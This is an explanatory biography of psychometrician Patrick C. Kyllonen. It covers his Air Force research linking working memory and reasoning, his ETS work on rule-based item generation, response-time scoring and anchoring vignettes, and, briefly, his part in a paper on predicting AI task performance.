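# Patrick C. Kyllonen: research on human abilities and the path to evaluating AI

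## Education, posts and the basics of ability testing

Patrick C. Kyllonen is an American psychologist who works in psychometrics, the science of measuring mental attributes with tests and questionnaires. Kyllonen researched learning and reasoning at US Air Force laboratories in Texas, then moved to Educational Testing Service (ETS), the organisation in Princeton, New Jersey, that runs the GRE and TOEFL examinations. Psychologists know Kyllonen mostly for a 1990 paper with Raymond Christal, an Air Force colleague. In it, the two argued that reasoning ability is largely working-memory capacity, meaning how much information a person can hold in mind while processing it.

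Readers outside psychology are more likely to know Kyllonen from a paper about AI. In 2026 *Nature* published *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for predicting which tasks an AI system will succeed at. Two of its 26 authors, Kyllonen and Jiyun Zu, work at ETS. In a 2025 preprint of the same title, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that the AI model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 79.8% on competition mathematics problems. That average gives no informed estimate of success on any single problem, even when one problem is plainly easy and another plainly hard. Test psychologists were involved because their field had long faced the same difficulty with human test-takers, and had learned to predict results by estimating characteristics of both the person and the question.

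### Career

Kyllonen earned a B.A. in experimental psychology from St. John's University in New York City and, in 1984, a Ph.D. in educational psychology from Stanford. The degrees and the date come from the committee biographies for *Defining Deeper Learning and 21st Century Skills*, a US National Academies study whose committee included Kyllonen. The city comes from Salzburg Global's *Patrick Kyllonen*.

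Kyllonen's Air Force work began soon after Stanford. *Theory-Based Cognitive Assessment* (Kyllonen, 1986) reports on work from October 1984 to September 1985 in the Manpower and Personnel Division of the Air Force Human Resources Laboratory, at Brooks Air Force Base in Texas. The division housed the Learning Abilities Measurement Program (LAMP), which did basic research on abilities and learning. By February 1988 Kyllonen's address was the University of Georgia's Institute for Behavioral Research, but *Cognitive Modeling of Learning Abilities* (Kyllonen and Christal, 1988) was still about LAMP and funded by the Air Force. Kyllonen also directed the Air Force laboratory's Cognitive Performance Division.

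In 1990 the Air Force consolidated its laboratories into four, and personnel research at Brooks came under one of them, Armstrong Laboratory. In 1997 it merged the four into the Air Force Research Laboratory, the name used in Kyllonen's later biographies (Wetsig, 2022, *AFRL celebrates unified science and technology enterprise*).

Kyllonen was directing the Center for New Constructs at ETS while the National Academies committee worked on its 2012 report, *Education for Life and Work*. By then, much of the research concerned noncognitive constructs, attributes such as conscientiousness or teamwork that ability tests do not aim to measure. By 2017 Kyllonen was senior research director of ETS's Center for Academic and Workforce Readiness and Success, according to the National Academies' *Biographical Sketches of Committee Members* (2017). The OECD's speaker biography, *Patrick Kyllonen*, refers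 to that directorship in the past tense and adds that several of the center's projects went into commercial use.

Kyllonen is now a Distinguished Presidential Appointee at ETS. In February 2026, ETS announced a four-year, $4 million grant from the US Department of Education for research on generative AI in college teaching. Kyllonen, of the ETS Research Institute, is one of the co-principal investigators (ETS, 2026).

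The American Psychological Association, through its division of educational psychology, and the American Educational Research Association both elected Kyllonen a fellow. ETS's *Patrick C. Kyllonen* also lists an Achievement Award from The Technical Cooperation Program, through which Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States share defence research. The award recognised work on the Trait-Self Description Personality Inventory, a questionnaire for use in five countries.

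### What a test score means

An item is a single question or task in a test. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological testing applied to AI models, lists formats that include multiple-choice questions, rating scales and short-answer questions. For example, an item might ask for the next number in the series 3, 6, 12, 24 to help measure reasoning ability. The attribute that a test is meant to measure is called a construct. Nobody can observe a construct directly, so nearly all of psychometrics concerns how to infer constructs from answers.

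Most of the evidence for that step consists of correlations. A correlation, r, describes how closely two sets of scores go together across a group of people. It ranges from −1 (a perfect linear relation in which one score falls as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relation) to +1 (a perfect linear relation in which both rise together). Squaring it gives the proportion of variance, or spread in scores, that the two measures share. A correlation of .80 means 64% shared variance (.80 × .80 = .64). It also means that the best guess for a person who scores two standard deviations above the mean on one test is 1.6 standard deviations above the mean on the other.

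Because shared variance is the square of the correlation, halving a correlation from .80 to .40 cuts the shared variance to a quarter, from 64% to 16%. *EEG Correlates of Verbal and Perceptual Reasoning* (2026) reports a correlation of .75 between two tests from the Cattell family, so they share only about 56% of their variance even though both are meant to measure intelligence.

Part of the remainder is random measurement error. A test is reliable if its scores are consistent, meaning that people would keep roughly the same standing if they took it again or took another version of it. In the usual model, each observed score is a true score plus random error, and reliability is the share of observed variance that comes from true scores. On a scale with a standard deviation of 15, a test with a reliability of .90 still has a typical error of nearly 5 points.

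Unreliability also lowers correlations. Under the usual model, the observed correlation equals the correlation between true scores multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Two tests of exactly the same construct, each with a reliability of .80, would therefore correlate at about .80, not 1. The same formula can be used to correct for unreliability: an observed correlation of .80 between two tests with reliabilities of .90 implies a true correlation of about .89. This correction matters when researchers ask whether two constructs with different names are the same, because the answer can depend on how much error they think they are removing.

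Validity is harder to achieve than reliability. In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Zhou and colleagues describe failures of validity as gaps between what an instrument is meant to measure and what it does measure. A mathematics test written in dense English may rank pupils very consistently and still partly measure reading ability. Psychometricians call the resulting differences in scores construct-irrelevant variance, and making the test more reliable does not remove them.

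One kind of evidence for a test's validity is how well its scores predict a later outcome, such as grades. Testers call the correlation between the two a validity coefficient, and it can look weak. In the 1986 paper, Kyllonen cited a study of the GRE, the US test for admission to graduate school. The verbal score correlated at .27 with first-year grades among 620 students in verbal fields, and the quantitative score at .28 among 529 students in quantitative fields. These correlations account for only 7% or 8% of the variance in grades.

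Kyllonen thought the main reason was probably restriction of range. Graduate schools admit people with high scores, so the students in the study differed too little in ability for the test to predict well. This is arithmetically plausible: if a test correlates at .50 with grades across everyone who might apply, and the scores of those admitted spread half as widely, the standard formula gives a correlation of about .28 within the admitted group. Whether the GRE's correlation among all applicants would have been .50 is unknown, because rejected applicants never earn graduate grades. Kyllonen also cited forty years of studies on military recruits, who vary much more than graduate students do. In Kyllonen's judgement, these studies had shown that test batteries of under three hours predicted later learning and performance remarkably well.

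### Why the tests correlate

A factor is an unobserved variable that researchers infer from the correlations among test scores. This kind of inference began in the early twentieth century, when the British psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do better than others on one cognitive test tend to do better on any other. He called this pattern of uniformly positive correlations the "positive manifold".

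Invented numbers show how a single factor can account for it. Suppose four tests each depend to some degree on one common factor. The strength of the dependence is the test's loading, which is simply its correlation with the factor. Let the loadings be .8 for vocabulary, .7 for arithmetic, .6 for figure series and .5 for word recall. If the tests have nothing else in common, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings:

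| | Arithmetic (.7) | Figure series (.6) | Word recall (.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary (.8) | .56 | .48 | .40 |
| Arithmetic (.7) | | .42 | .35 |
| Figure series (.6) | | | .30 |

Four loadings generate six correlations, so the idea can be tested and found wrong. If one factor explains the correlations, then splitting the four tests into two pairs and multiplying the correlations within each pair gives the same product for every split. Here, .56 × .30, .48 × .35 and .40 × .42 all equal .168. In practice, researchers start from the correlations and work back to the loadings. If one factor closely reproduces the correlations, it is a candidate for the general factor, or g, which is common to all cognitive tests.

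Spearman took g to be a quantity of "mental energy" that differs from person to person. His contemporary Godfrey Thomson showed that the same table could arise without any such quantity. If every test draws on a large sample of small, separate mental processes, any two tests will share some of them, so their scores will correlate positively. The correlations alone don't show which account is right, but they do support the more modest claim that a single number captures a good part of how people differ across tests.

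Louis Thurstone, an American psychometrician, thought a single number was too little. In 1938 Thurstone proposed seven relatively independent "primary mental abilities", among them verbal, spatial, deductive reasoning and memory abilities. Leaving aside error and whatever is peculiar to one test, a person's standing z on a test is then a weighted sum:

z = a₁F₁ + a₂F₂ + … + aₖFₖ

Each F is the person's level on one ability, and each a is the importance of that ability for the test. For example, a person might be 1.5 standard deviations above average in verbal ability and 0.5 below in spatial ability. For a task with weights of .8 on verbal ability and .1 on spatial ability, the prediction is 1.15, well above average. If the weights are reversed, as they might be for a map-reading task, the prediction is −0.25.

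One can therefore compare a task's profile of requirements with a person's profile of abilities. Kyllonen described this as a kind of "mental chemistry" and traced military job classification to it. The Air Force worked on the assumption that each specialty required its own pattern of aptitudes, and that recruits' patterns differed enough for the match to matter.

### Layers of ability

Spearman's and Thurstone's theories are less opposed than they look. The abilities Thurstone identified correlate positively with one another, so applying factor analysis to them produces a general factor again, one level up. Later theories differ mostly in what they place on each level.

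Raymond Cattell, who had worked with Spearman, divided general ability in two. Fluid intelligence is the ability to reason about new problems, where schooling gives little direct help. A typical test is completing an unfamiliar pattern of shapes. Crystallised intelligence is acquired knowledge and skill, such as vocabulary. The two correlate, presumably in part because people who reason well learn more from the same lessons. But fluid intelligence generally declines through adulthood, while vocabulary stays stable or grows.

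In *EEG Correlates of Verbal and Perceptual Reasoning*, older participants tended to score higher on Cattell's Culture Fair test, a standard measure of fluid intelligence (r = .51). But the participants averaged 124 on that test, against a population mean of 100, so they are a poor basis for conclusions about ageing in general.

The American psychologist John Carroll did the most to bring order to the field. Earlier researchers had used different tests, samples and methods of extracting factors, so their lists of abilities were hard to compare. For his 1993 survey, *Human Cognitive Abilities*, Carroll used one consistent procedure to reanalyse more than 460 datasets from decades of separate studies. His reanalysis produced three layers of abilities, with many narrow ones at the bottom, a handful of broad ones in the middle and a general factor at the top.

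The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model combines this hierarchy with the work of Cattell and his student John Horn. Inductive reasoning, the skill of finding the rule behind a set of examples, is a narrow ability. It belongs with deductive and quantitative reasoning under the broad ability of fluid reasoning. Vocabulary knowledge is a narrow ability under crystallised intelligence. Working memory, processing speed and visual processing are also broad abilities, and most versions of the model have about ten of these. Versions differ in whether they include a general factor, g, at the top, because Carroll thought the evidence for it was strong, whereas Horn rejected it and stopped at the broad abilities.

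Even a perfect hierarchy of this kind would describe only differences between people. If everyone had the same working-memory capacity, no factor for it would appear in any dataset, although everyone would still need it to reason. A high loading also doesn't show what steps a person takes to solve an item. In 1986 Kyllonen expected experimental psychology to fill that gap, and thought it quite likely that the result would be "a whole new system of psychometrics", with models of mental processes instead of lists of traits.

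## Working memory and reasoning: the Air Force research

The Air Force paid for research on mental processes because it wanted to select recruits better and assign them to jobs that suited them. In the 1986 paper, Kyllonen cited data showing that some people acquire skills and knowledge 10 to 20 times faster than others. Existing tests were poor at identifying the fast learners in advance. Kyllonen also expected recruiting to become harder, because the number of Americans aged 18 to 21 would soon fall by about 20% and stay low through the 1990s.

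Two years later, Kyllonen and Christal wrote that aptitude tests predicted no better than those available shortly after the Second World War. Psychologists had spent years analyzing existing tests to find the mental steps they required. Kyllonen and Christal argued that even if this work succeeded completely, it would only lead to new tests as good as the old ones. LAMP's researchers therefore tried first to find out why some people learn faster, then to build tests of whatever made the difference and check those tests against people's actual progress in short courses.

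### Four sources of learning ability

Kyllonen and Christal attributed differences in learning to four sources: knowledge, skills, processing speed and processing capacity, their term for working-memory capacity. Knowledge means facts and concepts, while skills are procedures and strategies that can be written as if-then rules. They called knowledge and skills "enablers" because every task has prerequisites of both kinds. They called speed and capacity "mediators" because these affect how well people can use what they already know.

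The model also divides learning into phases, following a theory by the psychologist John Anderson. A learner first memorises rules, then turns them into procedures through practice, and finally carries out the procedures almost automatically. Kyllonen and his Air Force colleague Dan Woltz illustrated this in *Role of Cognitive Factors in the Acquisition of Cognitive Skill* (1990) with logic gates, the circuit elements that turn incoming high or low signals into an outgoing one. An AND gate gives a high signal only if all its inputs are high, which they broke down into ten propositions. A beginner working out the output for one high and one low input must keep these in mind along with three propositions about the problem and one about the goal, fourteen in all. With practice, the learner stores in long-term memory the rule that an AND gate with one high and one low input gives a low output.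 Only the four propositions about the problem and the goal then need to stay in mind.

LAMP's experiments supported the four sources to different degrees. In studies of more than 2,500 people, the breadth of people's general knowledge correlated between .23 and .54 with how well they learned new, arbitrary facts. Kyllonen and Woltz suggested that knowledgeable people have more existing knowledge to connect new facts to.

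Skills were harder to study, because the obvious tests of general problem-solving skill are also tests of general intelligence. Memory techniques were an exception. A five-minute lesson in one of them raised scores on a word-pair learning task by roughly 20%. It also raised the correlation between general knowledge and learning from .28 to .49, presumably because people no longer differed in whether they knew the technique. Because the military could teach specific skills like this one, Kyllonen and Christal saw little sense in selecting recruits for them. They considered general problem-solving skills better candidates for a recruiting test because these were hard to train. They cited a review of more than 50 studies in which extensive coaching for the SAT, the US college admission test, raised scores by only about 17 to 34 points.

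Processing speed mattered in far fewer circumstances than working-memory capacity. People who could quickly judge whether two words had similar meanings were better at learning word pairs, but only when they had between half a second and two seconds to study each pair. Kyllonen and Woltz reported that, over many studies, they had found no other factor as important as working-memory capacity for learning cognitive skills.

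### Storing and processing at once

LAMP took its definition of working memory from the British psychologist Alan Baddeley. That definition covers both storing and processing information, so a test of working memory capacity has to make people do both at once.

Scientific American's *Working Memory and Fluid Reasoning* gives an example from this research. A person sees the letters H, N, C, followed by the instruction "Add 4", which means moving each letter four places along the alphabet. The answer is L, R, G.

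To reach the answer, the person counts on from H (I, J, K, L) while remembering N, C, the instruction and the number of places still to go. The person then has to remember L while counting on from N (O, P, Q, R), and both L and R while counting on from C to G. In LAMP's version, people entered all three letters together at the end, so they could not type each letter as they found it and then forget it.

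None of these steps is difficult alone, but counting takes attention away from remembering the other letters, and the letters passed while counting are easy to confuse with the ones to be remembered. Woltz demonstrated this competition for attention directly by asking people to remember either three or six digits while judging statements about their order, such as "8 does not come before 2". They judged the statements substantially less well when they had six digits to remember.

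Woltz also measured how long a word remains easy to process after someone has seen it, which some psychologists regarded as another limit of working memory. This measure did not correlate with performance on the tests that combined storage and processing. The term "working memory" thus covered at least two unrelated abilities, and the claim about reasoning concerns only the capacity to store and process information at the same time.

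### The 1990 paper

An early hint of that claim came from a 1987 study by Christal, in which the arithmetic reasoning test that the military gave to recruits loaded highly on a working-memory factor. Kyllonen and Christal (1990), in *Reasoning ability is (little more than) working-memory capacity?!*, then examined the relation in four studies, with 723, 412, 415 and 594 participants.

Kyllonen and Christal measured reasoning with established tests, including several adapted from a kit published by ETS. These included letter series, in which people continue a sequence, and letter sets, in which they look for the group of letters that breaks the rule the others follow. For working memory, they built tests to fit Baddeley's definition, including the letter-adding task.

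They then used factor analysis to estimate the correlation between a reasoning factor and a working-memory factor. Comparing factors instead of single tests should largely remove random error and the peculiarities of any one test. The correlations ranged from about .80 to .90, so the two factors shared about 64% to 81% of their variance. These correlations are very high for tests from two separate research traditions. Kyllonen and Woltz, describing the same four studies, put the correlation at around .90 and wrote that the result equated the two abilities.

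The 1990 paper is more cautious. Kyllonen and Christal found that reasoning correlated comparatively highly with general knowledge, whereas working memory correlated comparatively highly with processing speed. If the two were the same ability, they should have had the same correlations with everything else. In the title, "little more than" implies that reasoning involves something besides working memory, and the question mark leaves even that claim open. Kyllonen and Christal probably added the exclamation mark because they found the result startling or knew that readers would.

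### From correlation to cause

The claim in the title follows from these data only if the correlation really is very high, a correlation that high means the two abilities are nearly identical, and limited working memory is what limits reasoning.

The correlation was similarly large across four samples totaling 2,144 participants, so chance is not a serious explanation. The choice of tests is a bigger worry. In one of LAMP's working-memory tests, people are told that B follows A, that the pair A and B comes before the pair C and D, and that D precedes C. They must then pick out the order ABDC. This strains memory, but it also takes some deduction, which partly explains why such a test would correlate with reasoning tests. The letter-adding task is better evidence because it demands a lot of memory and hardly any reasoning.

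Later researchers, using other tests, found weaker relations. In *Working Memory and Intelligence* (2005), Phillip Ackerman, Margaret Beier and Mary Boyle combined the results of 86 samples and estimated a correlation of .479 between working memory and the general factor, g, or 23% shared variance. In *Working Memory Capacity and Fluid Intelligence Are Strongly Related Constructs* (2005), Kane, Hambrick and Conway agreed that the two abilities were not identical but thought this estimate too low. They reanalysed 14 datasets covering more than 3,100 people and found a median correlation of .72, or 52% shared variance.

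The disagreement arises partly because Ackerman and colleagues compared working memory with g, while Kane and colleagues compared it with fluid intelligence, which is closer to the reasoning that Kyllonen and Christal had measured. The two groups also used different methods. Ackerman and colleagues corrected correlations for unreliability, which removes random error but not the effects of features specific to one test, such as its use of digits or shapes. Kane and colleagues relied on studies that estimated each factor from several tests, which removes most of those effects as well.

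A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that working memory and reasoning truly correlate at .72, and that a researcher measures each with a single test whose factor loading is .7 and whose reliability is .80. The two tests will correlate at .72 × .7 × .7, or about .35. Correcting for unreliability raises that to .44, still far below .72. The two published estimates are therefore less contradictory than they look. For the question Kyllonen and Christal asked, .72 is the more relevant figure, and even at that correlation almost half of the variance is unshared.

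Even a correlation of .90 between working memory and reasoning would not establish that they are nearly identical. If reasoning correlated at .50 with general knowledge, working memory could correlate at .90 with reasoning and still have any correlation with general knowledge from about .07 to .83. Two abilities can rank people in nearly the same order yet relate quite differently to a third. Kyllonen and Christal found that working memory and reasoning differed in this way in their correlations with general knowledge and processing speed.

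The causal step is the weakest. The mechanism is plausible, since anyone who loses track of a rule or an intermediate result will get the problem wrong. Kyllonen and Woltz could also cite studies in which general ability predicted performance best early in learning, when the memory load is high. When the task prevented people from turning rules into procedures, ability kept predicting performance however much they practised. But those studies measured general ability, which Kyllonen and Woltz presumed depends heavily on working memory.

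A correlation also doesn't show which ability causes the other. People who reason well may find better strategies for memory tests, or something else, such as control of attention, may help with both. Kyllonen and Christal pointed to a similar complication in 1988. Baddeley's theory includes a "central executive", which coordinates the separate stores of working memory. Kyllonen and Christal described its work as monitoring one's own problem-solving, carrying out general strategies and adapting to changing demands. Much of reasoning is then part of working memory by definition, so saying that working memory causes reasoning explains little.

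If people fail at reasoning problems because they run out of working memory, then having more of it should help most on the problems that demand the most of it. Alexander Burgoyne and colleagues tested this prediction in *Is Working Memory Capacity a Causal Factor in Fluid Intelligence?* (2019) and did not find the effect. One negative result doesn't rule out a causal role, especially a partial one. Still, the evidence as a whole supports a close relation between two distinguishable abilities, so the claim that reasoning ability is "little more than" working memory capacity is too strong.

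### Did the new tests predict learning better?

The Air Force could make use of a good predictor without knowing what caused what. The benchmark was the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery (ASVAB), which covers ten subjects, from word knowledge to mechanical comprehension. Christal (1991), in *Comparative Validities of ASVAB and LAMP Tests for Logic Gates Learning*, taught recruits in basic training about logic gates and compared how well the ASVAB and LAMP tests predicted their learning.

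In the first study, 448 recruits used a computer to learn the rules for three kinds of logic gate and then solved 360 problems, with an explanation after every mistake. Christal treated accuracy as a measure of how well they had learned the rules, and response time as a measure of how far practice had turned the rules into skill. A working-memory factor correlated at .53 with overall accuracy, the highest correlation of any factor, but its correlation with response time was close to zero. The best predictor of response time was processing speed, with a correlation of .35.

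*Validity of Measures of Cognitive Processes and General Ability for Learning* (Roznowski, Dickter and colleagues, 2000) used much longer courses. Its participants were recruited through a temporary employment agency, so the military had not already selected them by test score. A computer tutor taught 344 of them the principles of electric circuits in 5 to 26 hours, with an average of 11.5. Another 402 learned parts of a flight engineer's job, such as deciding from charts and weather data whether a plane could safely take off.

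By then, Kyllonen had organised LAMP's tests into a grid. It paired each of six processes (working memory, general knowledge, processing speed, fact learning, skill learning and induction) with verbal, quantitative and spatial material, giving 18 types of test. Roznowski and colleagues compared 16 of these types with the Armed Forces Qualification Test (AFQT), a composite of four ASVAB tests.

The table gives the percentage of variance in learning that each set of tests predicted.

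| Study and outcome | Military tests alone | LAMP-type tests alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christal: accuracy on logic gates | 21 | 41 | 43 |
| Christal: response time on logic gates | 0 | 21 | 20 |
| Roznowski and colleagues: final test on electricity | 53 | 53 | 57 |
| Roznowski and colleagues: time to master electricity | 46 | 53 | 55 |
| Roznowski and colleagues: final test on flight engineering | 72 | 76 | 83 |

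The figures include an adjustment for the number of tests, because adding predictors always seems to improve prediction a little in the sample at hand. This adjustment is why the combined figure for response time is slightly lower than the figure for the LAMP tests alone.

Christal's results appear to favor LAMP decisively, and some of the obvious objections to them fail. One is that the recruits had taken the ASVAB months earlier but took the LAMP tests on the same day as the course. Christal therefore gave another group of 312 recruits several ASVAB tests again on the day of the course, and concluded that timing did not explain the difference. Restriction of range did not explain it either. After correcting for it, Christal estimated that the LAMP tests still added 17 to 21 percentage points among Air Force applicants, and 13 to 20 in a broader sample of young people.

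The similarity between the LAMP tests and the course is harder to dismiss. Both ran on computers, and solving a gate problem was very nearly a working-memory test, because recruits had to hold a set of rules in mind while working through the signals. Christal argued that most of this overlap was a genuine part of the task. Even so, results from a two-hour course on logic gates are weak evidence of how well the tests would predict success in, say, a mechanics course lasting months.

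In the longer courses, the LAMP-type tests added only 4 to 11 points. They had less to add because the AFQT already predicted so much. The AFQT also correlated at .78 with overall accuracy on the new tests, whereas Roznowski and colleagues give .48 for the corresponding correlation in Christal's study. The gain is still worth having for an organisation that trains thousands of people a year, although it has to be weighed against three hours of additional testing.

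One of LAMP's original questions was whether computer tasks would reveal abilities that paper tests missed. Roznowski and colleagues concluded that a single general factor could account for both the old tests and the new ones. A factor based on both sets of tests also predicted final scores better than one based on the ASVAB alone. On this view, LAMP had broadened the measurement of general ability more than it had discovered new abilities. The data don't settle the question, because a model with three correlated general factors fitted about equally well, and Roznowski and colleagues preferred the single factor partly because it was simpler.

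In *Organization and Components of Psychomotor Ability* (2000), Kyllonen, Scott Chaiken and William Tirre also reported finding a general factor in psychomotor tests, which require people to control and time their movements.

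## Speed, personality and teamwork: the research at ETS

LAMP's researchers designed tests around the mental steps they wanted to measure. Test designers can write individual questions the same way. This matters to an organisation like ETS, which needs new questions because old ones stop being useful once too many people have seen them. Testers normally have to try a new question on hundreds of people to learn how hard it is. If they knew what makes a question hard, a computer could produce new ones at a chosen difficulty.

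### Writing items by rule

Kyllonen and the psychologist Sidney Irvine edited a book on this subject, *Item Generation for Test Development* (2002), which ETS lists as *Generating Items for Cognitive Tests*. Irvine called the features that change an item's difficulty "radicals" and those that don't "incidentals". In *Use of Response Time for Measuring Cognitive Ability* (2016), Kyllonen and Zu describe items such as "Tom is taller than Fred, Fred is shorter than Mike, who's shortest". Changing the names should not affect the difficulty, but changing the first comparison to "Fred is not as tall as Tom" probably makes the item harder.

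Kyllonen, Hartman and colleagues (2018), in *General fluid/inductive reasoning battery for a high-ability population*, used such rules to build a set of difficult reasoning tests. They explain the rules for number series with this item:

2, 4, 6, 7, 9, 11, 12, 14, __

The numbers come in groups of three. Within a group, each number is two more than the last, and each new group starts one higher than the previous group ended. The blank is third in its group, so the answer is 16. Starting from 5 instead of 2 gives a new item with the same structure: 5, 7, 9, 10, 12, 14, 15, 17, __. Longer groups or more relations to track make the item harder. In an earlier study that Kyllonen and colleagues cite, the number of things a solver had to keep in mind explained most of the differences in difficulty between series items. That fits the claim that reasoning depends on working memory, although it concerns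 why some items are harder, not why some people do better.

In the matrix test, people complete a pattern of shapes. The designers used four kinds of rule to make the patterns. Shapes could add together across a row or column, rotate, change position within a cell, or be distributed across the grid. The designers combined up to three rules at a time to make 20 item models, and they could fill each model with any of 26 families of shapes. Each wrong answer differed from the right one by a single element or rule, so people could not rely on a rough impression of the pattern.

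The battery was meant for research on whether training can raise fluid intelligence. Kyllonen had edited a book partly about such efforts, *Extending Intelligence: Enhancement and New Constructs* (2008), with Richard Roberts and Lazar Stankov. A study published the same year reported that practising a working-memory task improved fluid intelligence, but attempts to repeat the result had mixed success. Many of these studies used only one reasoning test. People who see the same items before and after training can also improve by remembering the answers. Kyllonen and colleagues therefore wanted several tests, each with two equally difficult versions that were hard enough to leave able people room to improve.

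For three studies, they recruited 3,067, 2,511 and 801 people from an online panel in the United States. Participants ranged from third-year undergraduates to people with doctorates. They tried out the items in the first two studies, and a computer then selected sets matched in difficulty and precision.

The rules did not control difficulty as well as the designers had hoped. On average, people got only 9% of the first set of number items right, and about half ran out of time on a typical item. One of the harder kinds begins 6, 4, 1, 5, 6. Each number after the first two is the sum of the previous two, and if that sum has two digits, they are added together. The next number is therefore 2, because 5 + 6 = 11 and 1 + 1 = 2. The team wrote easier number items and allowed two minutes for each, but the average rose only to 14%. Rules can generate items easily, but the designers still needed to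 test thousands of people to find out how hard these items were.

In the third study, the letter series had a reliability of .95, the arrow and number series .89 each, and the matrices .88. The last three fell just short of the .90 target, so the paper's summary that every test exceeded it is slightly overstated. Scores correlated between .49 and .66 with Cattell's Culture Fair test, which is good evidence that the battery measures fluid intelligence. Correlations with self-reported scores on the mathematics part of the SAT were only .12 to .17. The researchers suggested that similarly weak results in the first study arose because the sample was too highly selected and people may have misreported their scores. None of the three studies tested people before and after training, so it is still unknown whether the battery can detect a real gain.

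The method has spread beyond research tests. *Programming experience associated with neural efficiency during figural reasoning* describes an intelligence battery that is widely used in German-speaking countries and whose designers used rules to generate every subtest.

### What a fast answer means

Computers also record how long people spend on each item. Kyllonen and Zu explain why this time does not work as a second measure of ability, even though an able person should presumably need less of it.

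Someone may answer slowly because they think slowly or because they are being careful, and a fast correct answer may be a lucky guess. People can also trade accuracy for speed, with little prompting. One of the two authors, presumably Kyllonen, once gave several hundred military trainees a simple reaction-time test. Trainees who were told after each answer only whether it was right averaged 98% correct at about 700 milliseconds per answer. Those told only how long they had taken averaged 90% at about 500 milliseconds. Two people with those results could therefore have the same ability and differ only in whether they were aiming for accuracy or speed.

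On harder items, people also differ in how soon they give up. The time before a wrong answer then shows how long someone was willing to try, but not whether more time would have led to the right answer. Kyllonen and Zu cite an analysis by the psychometrician David Thissen that estimated each person's ability and general slowness together. The two correlated at .94 on a matrix test without a time limit, so ranking people from fastest to slowest would have almost reversed their order of ability. The correlation was .68 on verbal analogies and about zero on a spatial test.

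Setting a time limit for the whole test does not solve the problem. In another study they cite, Oliver Wilhelm and Ralf Schulze gave reasoning tests with either a tight time limit or a limit two and a half times as long. Separate measures of processing speed correlated at .49 with scores under the tight limit and .34 with scores under the longer one. If a test is supposed to measure reasoning, the extra influence of speed is construct-irrelevant variance.

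David Wright and Ian Dennis described a more ambitious idea in a chapter of *Learning and Individual Differences* (1999), a book that Kyllonen edited with Phillip Ackerman and Richard Roberts. They gave people two, three, four or five seconds to solve problems like the one about Tom and Fred. They treated the deadline as another radical, a way of making an item harder without changing what it measures. When they presented the work at a conference, other researchers doubted that the deadline left the measure unchanged, partly because severe deadlines might measure how people cope with anxiety.

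Later evidence supports the doubters. Ivailo Partchev and colleagues took answers to a verbal analogies test with a generous time limit and rescored them as if the limit had been shorter. Speed and accuracy were essentially uncorrelated, and as the limit got shorter, the scores gradually changed from a measure of accuracy to a measure of speed. A time limit therefore affects what the test measures as well as how hard it is.

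Testers can instead tell people exactly how speed and accuracy will count. Under one rule that Kyllonen and Zu discuss, a correct answer earns the number of seconds left and a wrong answer loses the same number:

score = ±(time limit − time taken)

With a limit of 20 seconds, answering after 5 seconds scores 15 if right and −15 if wrong. On a yes-or-no item, someone who guesses blindly after one second is equally likely to gain or lose 19 points, so the average is zero. If wrong answers scored zero, the same guess would earn 9.5 points on average. The rule discourages guessing, but the score still combines speed, accuracy and the person's choice between them. The rule is best suited to purposes where a quick correct answer is worth more than a slow one.

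Explaining a rule can be difficult too. In an unpublished study, one of the authors and Wright showed military trainees a graph of their correct answers against time and asked them to make the line steeper. The researchers gave this up because the graph was too demanding for people unfamiliar with such graphs.

### Comparing self-ratings

Care and persistence make reasoning harder to measure, but schools and employers value them. In *Education for Life and Work*, Kyllonen and the rest of the National Academies committee divided the skills young people need into cognitive, intrapersonal (such as conscientiousness) and interpersonal (such as teamwork). Cognitive skills were modestly but consistently linked to later success. Researchers had studied the other two groups much less, and within those groups conscientiousness had the strongest links to success. The committee also found few good measures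 of intrapersonal and interpersonal skills.

The usual measure is a questionnaire in which people rate themselves, and the ratings are hard to compare. A student surrounded by very hard workers may give a lower rating for effort than an equally hard-working student elsewhere. Some people also avoid the ends of any scale, while others prefer them. Kyllonen and Bertling (2014), in *Innovative Questionnaire Assessment Methods to Increase Cross-Country Comparability*, discussed an example of this problem in PISA, the OECD's international survey of 15-year-olds. Within countries, students who reported more confidence and motivation in mathematics tended to do slightly better at it, but countries with higher average ratings tended to have lower average achievement.

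Anchoring vignettes are meant to correct for differences in how people use a rating scale. Students rate themselves and also the imaginary people described in a few short vignettes. Because everyone reads the same vignettes, differences in those ratings should reflect differences in standards. Researchers then recode each student's self-rating by where it falls among the student's vignette ratings. With three vignettes there are seven possible positions, from 1 (below the low vignette) through 4 (level with the medium one) to 7 (above the high one).

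Suppose two students both rate their own perseverance as 3:

| | Low vignette | Medium vignette | High vignette | Own rating | Recoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First student | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Second student | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The first student's self-rating of 3 falls between the medium and high vignettes, which is position 5. The second student's 3 matches the medium vignette, which is position 4. The first student judges other people more severely, so the same self-rating gives a higher position.

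This works only if everyone understands the vignettes the same way and judges themselves by the standard they apply to others. It also requires people to put the vignettes in the right order. If a student rates the low vignette 3, the medium one 2 and the high one 4, a self-rating of 3 could belong anywhere from position 2 to position 5.

Kyllonen and Bertling tried the method on data from the PISA 2012 field trial, which had 200 to 1,000 students per country. Recoding strengthened the positive correlations between students' attitudes and their mathematics scores, and turned the negative country-level correlations positive. *Effects of anchoring vignettes on comparability and predictive validity of student self-reports* (He, Buchholz and Klieme, 2017) then analysed ratings of teachers' support and classroom management from 296,415 students in 64 countries and regions in the main survey. The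 recoded answers were generally more comparable across cultures.

Recoding with three vignettes also changed the top three places for teachers' support from Albania, Kazakhstan and Jordan to Shanghai, Macao and Singapore. Kyllonen and his colleagues took this as a sign that the method corrects for modesty among Asian students. But the share of students who put the teacher-support vignettes in the wrong order ranged from 11% in Russia to 63% in Albania, so the correction was much less reliable in some places than in others.

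Matthias von Davier, Shin and two colleagues raised a more basic objection in *The Effects of Vignette Scoring on Reliability and Validity of Self-Reports* (2018). They showed that recoding can increase reliability and correlations even when the original answers are random. One of the colleagues was Stankov, who had worked with Kyllonen on *Extending Intelligence* and the reasoning battery.

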